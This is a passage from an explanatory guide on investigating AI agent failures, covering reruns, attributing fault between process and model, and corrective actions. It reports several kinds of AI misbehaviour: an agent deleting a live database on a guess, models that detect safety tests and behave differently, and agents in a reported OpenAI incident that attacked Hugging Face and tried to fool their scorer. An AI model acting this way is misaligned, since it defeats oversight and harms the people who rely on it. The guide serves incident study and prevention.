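In the study, Anthropic's models misbehaved more when the environment contained more irrelevant text, while Meta's misbehaved less. When the firm tests a longer, clearer instruction, it should therefore also test one made equally long by adding irrelevant text.

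The first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. Adjusting a scenario until the agent fails selects an unusually bad combination of features, so removing any one of them will tend to lower the failure rate. The researchers reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

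### Dividing the failures between process and model

Their measure of the strategic share also works for a simple comparison of process and model. Suppose another firm's agent sends out monthly invoices and bills some customers twice. The firm repairs the process by stating the billing period and giving the agent a list of invoices already sent. It also tries a different model. Each of the four combinations gets 100 runs:

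| Process | Model | Failed runs | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| Repaired | Original | 10 | 6% to 17% |
| Original | Replaced | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| Repaired | Replaced | 5 | 2% to 11% |

Both changes together remove 55 failures per 100 runs. How many of these belong to the process depends on which change the firm makes first:

| Order of repair | Removed by repairing the process | Removed by replacing the model |
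|---|---|---|
| Process first | 60 − 10 = 50 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Model first | 40 − 5 = 35 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Average | 42.5 | 12.5 |

The average over all possible orders is called the *Shapley value*, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. It attributes 42.5 of the 55 points (77%) to the process and 12.5 (23%) to the model. With 100 runs in each cell, sampling error alone means the process's share could be roughly 35 to 50 points and the model's roughly 5 to 20.

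The separate falls in the old database case added up to 372%, so they could not serve as shares. The Shapley value avoids this because its parts always add up to the total. But the shares still depend on which repairs the firm compares:

| What the firm compares | Process | Model | Share of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes above | 42.5 | 12.5 | 77% |
| A much stronger model, with 6 failures in the original process and 3 in the repaired one | 26.5 | 30.5 | 46% |
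| The original replacement, but software that makes double billing impossible | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The original failure is the same in all these rows. A vendor could blame the process by choosing a modest replacement model and a strict process repair, and an operator could blame the model by doing the opposite. Anyone who reports such a share should therefore state both repairs and publish the four failure rates. The rates also show what the firm would gain in practice. Once it has repaired the process, the new model lowers failures only from 10 to 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

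The shares describe the failure rate over many runs, so they can't show what caused any one double bill.

### When a rerun is weak evidence

A model may detect that a rerun is a test and behave differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a study by Neo Research that measured how often models detected a test and adjusted to it. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The study used fictional scenarios about threats to the model, so a copy of an ordinary office job may look less like a test.

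An investigator can't always tell from the reasoning whether this has happened. OpenAI found that after heavy training, some reasoning focused so much on how a test might work that researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in one. A model may also notice an artificial setting without changing its behaviour. In the funding email experiment, runs where Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test had nearly the same disclosure rates as the others. An investigator can make the same comparison, and should keep obvious signs, such as a folder named "rerun", out of the restored system.

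Rare failures take many runs to study. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, an investigator needs about 3/*p* runs, where *p* is the failure rate. That is 30 runs at a rate of 10% and 3,000 at 0.1%. Measuring an improvement takes even more. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,700 runs of each version. Starting each run just before the decisive step can help, because a failure that is rare over the whole job may be common from that point.

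Even a perfect copy can't replay the original run, because the model's choices vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that treats this variation as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that each realistic run has its own sequence of decisions and observations, so two runs rarely match closely enough for researchers to compare the model's internal activity step by step. Researchers can compare failure rates without such a match, but this can't show what happened inside the model during the original run.

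Cases that involve live services are also hard to rerun, because a website or a colleague's inbox will have changed since the failure. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI behaviour, describes software by Cherep and colleagues that intercepts web pages on their way to an agent and alters one feature, such as a price or a rating. An investigator could use this approach to hold the rest of a page constant. They could also have a language model imitate the missing service, but the model's answers may differ from those the agent received.

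Some missing information can't be replaced. If the firm no longer has the list of databases that its agent received, it can't tell whether the list included the dates of last use, but it can rerun the job with and without them. If the agent deletes the archive in 30 of 100 runs without the dates and in 28 of 100 with them, the missing record hardly matters. If the figures are 30 and 2, the diagnosis depends on what the original list contained, and more reruns won't recover that.

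## Writing the finding and choosing the correction

After the reruns, the investigator has to turn the failure rates into a finding that other people can check and act on. Four findings are possible: the model was enough to cause the failure, the process was enough, the failure needed both, or the record isn't sufficient to tell. Few agents fail in every run, so a fault counts as "enough" if the failure stays about as common when that fault is the only one present.

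| Finding | Repaired process, same model | Same process, another suitable model | What else the finding needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was enough | Fails about as often | Rarely fails | The model's input held a clear instruction and the relevant facts, and it could have asked or stopped |
| The process was enough | Rarely fails | Fails about as often | Most competent people with the same material would have done the same |
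| The failure needed both | Rarely fails | Rarely fails | Evidence of a fault in each |
| The record can't decide | Unknown, or too few runs | Unknown, or too few runs | The name of the missing record, and what it would have settled |

Real results often don't match any row exactly. In the invoice case, repairing the process cut double billing from 60 runs in 100 to 10, while replacing the model cut it only to 40. The nearest finding is "The process was enough", with a note that the model made double billing more common. If a failure stays common after either repair alone, each fault was enough to cause it and the firm has to correct both.

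For this comparison, the investigator should repair only the information, options and incentives that the model had, because the definition of a model error depends on them. Removing the agent's permission to delete should be treated as a correction instead. It would prevent the loss with any model, however bad, so an investigator who counted it as a repair would blame the process every time.

Even if the model was enough to cause the failure, its intent is still unknown. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model can take a bad action for benign reasons, and that researchers investigating alarming behaviour have mostly found such reasons. The investigator should therefore write "model error" and reserve "misalignment" for cases that pass the separate tests for it.

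An undecided finding is useful only if it is specific. If the firm had lost the database list its agent received, the investigator would need to name that list in the finding and explain that it would have shown whether the agent had the dates of last use. Until the list was found, the firm should not blame the vendor or the employee by default. The correction would be to start saving the agent's inputs.

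### A finding for the lost archive

Suppose the firm did save the list, and it shows the names of both databases but no dates. The finding could then read:

> *Event.* The agent deleted `customers_archive`, which the accounts department reads every month. The employee meant `customers_2023`. *Cause.* The failure required faults in both the process and the model. "Remove the old database" fitted two databases, the system prompt told the agent to finish without consulting anyone, and the agent had no way to ask. The model had both names in its input and guessed, although it could have stopped and reported the problem. *Evidence.* The agent deleted the wrong database in 30 of 100 reruns of the unchanged job. The number fell to 9 when the agent could ask and the prompt allowed it, to 2 when the instruction named `customers_2023`, and to 3 when a stronger model did the unchanged job. Of 20 employees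 who saw the same approval screen, 17 approved the deletion. *Confidence.* Confidence is high that the process contributed and moderate that the model did. *Evidence against.* The firm tested only one other model, which was stronger. If comparable models guess as often as this one, the process was enough to cause the failure by itself. *Correction.* The administrator will make two changes this week. The agent's account will no longer be able to delete a database that anyone has read in the past 90 days, and a deletion request will have to name the database. The administrator will report any blocked attempts after 60 days.

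The two confidence levels differ because the evidence for them differs in strength. The 95% interval for the rate is 22–40% for the unchanged job and 5–16% for the job with a working way to ask. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. The evidence that the model was at fault comes from a single substitute, and the firm chose a better model for it. The finding doesn't divide the fault between process and model by percentage, because any such split depends on which repairs the firm compares.

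The finding mentions the approver only in describing the test of his screen. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a US guide for hospitals that investigate harm to patients, lists naming individuals as the cause as a sign of a failing review. It also does not accept "human error" as a root cause. If a well-trained nurse makes a mistake in ordinary conditions, disciplining her does not change those conditions for the other nurses.

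The same argument doesn't rule out "model error" as a finding, because all copies of a model share the same network, so a vendor that corrects the model corrects every copy. The vendor should still ask what in the model's training produced the error, just as a hospital asks what led the nurse to make hers.

### Where to intervene

Changing something other than the largest cause of a failure is sometimes the best way to prevent the next one. In the PocketOS case, the model decided to delete, but the delay on deletions that the cloud provider later added would have let the founder undo it. A better model can also make up for a fault in the process. In the firm's reruns, the stronger model mostly handled an instruction that half the readers had misread.

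Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays two cases from Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. At a large US retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At an electronics company, a mistake in a prompt put an 85% discount on a flagship device for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

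Walter attributes both failures to the prompt. That may be right, though nobody has published the prompts. The retailer's system sent more than 3,000 emails an hour. A limit of 100 an hour would have kept the number of affected customers below 600, whether the prompt or the model was at fault. Software that rejects any price cut above 30% would likewise have stopped the discount. A firm can set both limits with little effort, before anyone has settled the cause.

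Such limits don't stop an agent from guessing. An agent that can't delete a database in use may still guess which file to edit or which customer to refund. The firm that lost its archive therefore still has a reason to send its reruns to the vendor, even after making another such loss nearly impossible.

### Stronger and weaker corrections

RCA2 stands for "root cause analysis and action". The National Patient Safety Foundation added "action" because a review is a waste of time if it doesn't lead to a correction that works, and hospitals had seen the same events recur after completed reviews. The guide includes an *action hierarchy*, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from a scheme for worker safety. The hierarchy ranks corrections higher the less they rely on people remembering to do the right thing.

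The stronger actions change equipment or surroundings. For example, a hospital can use tube connectors that physically won't fit the wrong device, or replace a revolving door where patients fall. Intermediate actions include software changes, checklists and lighter workloads. Warnings, new policies and training are weaker actions. According to the guide, these weaker actions are often necessary but unlikely to keep patients safe by themselves. The guide recommends that each review include at least one stronger or intermediate action.

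Nobody wrote the hierarchy for AI agents, so the classification below works by analogy:

| Correction | Closest hospital category | Strength | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "ask if the target is unclear" to the prompt | New policy | Weaker | The model may not apply it, or another line may contradict it |
| Require a colleague's click before a deletion | Double check | Weaker | The colleague may not know the databases |
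| Stop counting closed jobs | Decrease in workload | Intermediate at best | Approvers may be careless for other reasons |
| Have the agent send the requester the database's name and date of last use, and wait for a reply | Read-back of an order | Intermediate | The requester may confirm without reading |
| Rename `customers_archive` to `accounts_live` | Removal of look-alikes | Intermediate | The next pair of names may be just as confusing |
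| Retrain or replace the model | Software modification | Intermediate | Wrong deletions become rarer but stay possible |
| Remove the right to delete databases in use | Forcing function | Stronger | Somebody may restore the right for convenience |

The required click ranks low, though a firm may think of human approval as its main safeguard. The guide ranks a *double check*, where one person reviews another's calculation, below *redundancy*, where two nurses calculate the dose independently. For the firm, redundancy would mean having a second employee read the request and pick the database before seeing the agent's choice.

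Retraining is the category that applies least well to models. Training staff ranks low because people forget and new colleagues arrive. A retrained model keeps its training from one job to the next, and every customer who receives it gets the same change, so retraining a model is closer to a software modification. However, the firm can't do the retraining itself and doesn't control when the vendor will.

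A correction ranked as weak can also have a larger measured effect than one ranked above it. Naming the database cut wrong deletions from 30 to 2 in 100, a bigger drop than from letting the agent ask, which ranks as intermediate. But the reruns only show what happens when somebody writes a clear instruction. A policy of naming the database depends on every employee remembering it, and in six months one of them will write "the old one" again. The firm can turn this weak action into a strong one with a request form that can't be submitted until the employee has picked a database from a list.

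### Showing that the correction worked

The investigator first tests the correction on new runs of the restored case that weren't used to choose it, and on some ordinary jobs. The ordinary jobs are needed because a prompt that stops wrong deletions might also stop the agent from deleting anything, which the restored case alone wouldn't reveal.

Monitoring comes next, because people and vendors keep changing the system. The National Patient Safety Foundation calls for at least one measure for every action, with an expected result, a date and one named person responsible, since a committee dilutes responsibility. *Process measures* show whether the change happened, and *outcome measures* show whether it helped. A hospital with a new hand gel system might watch 100 patient encounters and expect staff to use the gel in 95, then look for a 20% fall in infections. The firm could check that 95 of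 the next 100 deletion requests name a database, and count how often the agent still tries to delete one that is in use.

A quiet period proves less than it seems to. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), a checklist for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days and audits to confirm 12 to 18 months of sustained adherence. A calculation shows why the longer period matters. Suppose the firm's agent handles 20 deletion requests every 60 days, and one request in 20 is as vague as the original. The old agent picks the wrong database for 30% of vague requests, and 85% of people who see the old screen approve, so 25.5% of vague requests end in a loss, or about 1.28% of all requests. If the correction did nothing at all, the chance of seeing no loss would be:

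| Period | Requests | Chance of no loss without any improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20 | 0.9872²⁰ ≈ 77% |
| 12 months | about 120 | 0.9872¹²⁰ ≈ 21% |
| 18 months | about 180 | 0.9872¹⁸⁰ ≈ 10% |

At the 60-day meeting, "it hasn't happened again" is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Blocked attempts are more informative because they happen more often than the losses did. The firm should also repeat the rerun whenever the vendor changes the model or harness, since the results apply only to the version tested.

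### Who investigates, and what they gain

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. In a 2026 Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 leaders, about a quarter named the employee who used the agent, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

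In Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the same study, study co-author Jeremy Korst says that when he put the question to senior executives, they most often answered that they had never thought about it. In the survey, 48% of managers let AI do work that a person must approve first, so many firms rely on the kind of check that the hospital guide ranks as weaker.

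The wording of such questions matters a good deal. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports a survey by Avalara, which sells tax software, in which 22% named the vendor "where contractually specified" and 23% said that nobody was responsible or that it was unclear. Neither survey is evidence about causes, but both show that the people who commission an investigation often haven't decided beforehand who will have to act on it, so each of them is free to prefer a finding that places the fault elsewhere.

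| Who investigates | Convenient finding | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the model | The customer's instructions or permissions were at fault | The same model's failure rate after the customer repairs them |
| The firm that deployed it | The model was at fault | The full prompt, the permissions and reruns with other models |
| A manager | The operator was careless | Other employees' decisions on the same screen, with the same workload |
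| The operator | Nobody could have caught it | The same test |

Amazon attributed an outage to access controls, which fits the first row. A convenient finding can still be correct, so the last column gives a test that someone with a different interest can run.

In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, head of the software company Archive360, argues that the organisation deploying an agent "must own accountability for how it is used", though he allows that a provider may share responsibility for a defect. Donna Wilczek of Basware, another software company, says that accountability follows ownership of the process, "not proximity to the mistake". Her rule would protect the firm's approver, who was nearest to the deletion but controlled very little. It would also suit vendors, because the customer usually owns the process.

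The hospital guide addresses these interests through its choice of team. It recommends a team of four to six people that starts work within 72 hours. The team interviews the people who took part in the event but doesn't include them. Managers of the affected area may comment on the proposed actions but don't have the final say over the team's work. Top management then approves or rejects each action and should explain any rejection to the team. A small firm may not have four uninvolved people, but at the least, the administrator who granted the broad access shouldn't decide whether that access mattered.

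### The outside investigation at OpenAI

An outside investigator has less reason to protect the company, but usually depends on it for access. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, shows how much that dependence matters. OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week as an outside one, a single joint report by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes the outside report as an analysis released by two testing organisations.

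| | OpenAI's investigation | The outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Its own systems | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, with more data on request |
| Access to the main model | OpenAI says it withdrew the model from its researchers after the incident | None |
| Scope | OpenAI's choice | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
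| Check by the other side | The outside team didn't see OpenAI's report in advance or verify it | OpenAI gave comments on the draft |

Greenblatt and the METR employees spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The first visit was planned to last two days, and OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, and they revised their report substantially. Someone who read only the first version would have seen findings based on a selected sample without knowing what the sample lacked.

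Under the agreement, the team could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how to address it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs worked. The team could describe in detail what the agents did, including their attempts to fool the scorer, but because of these limits it could not establish whether the model was enough to cause the attack. It also didn't have the main model, so it couldn't run the controlled reruns that would have helped answer that question.

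The investigators report two further limits. They didn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced some of their wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Because the transcripts were so long, they also left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

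Some of these disclosures make the report more credible because readers can see where to doubt it. Any finding, internal or external, is more credible if it states who set the questions, which records the investigator could not get, who could change the text, and who paid. OpenAI had better access than the outside team, and its own report may be accurate throughout, but the outside team's work doesn't confirm it.

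### What reporting laws ask about causes

Some companies have to report serious incidents to an authority, but the law requires less information about causes than an investigator would want. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The EU has since changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so providers need to check which date applies to theirs.

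California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to state a cause.

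The EU has gone further for general-purpose models, at least on paper. Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of its code of practice for these models, from 2025, called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". The EU had not yet described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to use, so a developer could have met the request with a single sentence about a customer's settings.

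Neither statute is likely to cover the loss of the firm's archive, which injured nobody and involved an ordinary office tool. The vendor will probably learn what its model did only if the firm sends it the finding, with the saved inputs and the reruns.
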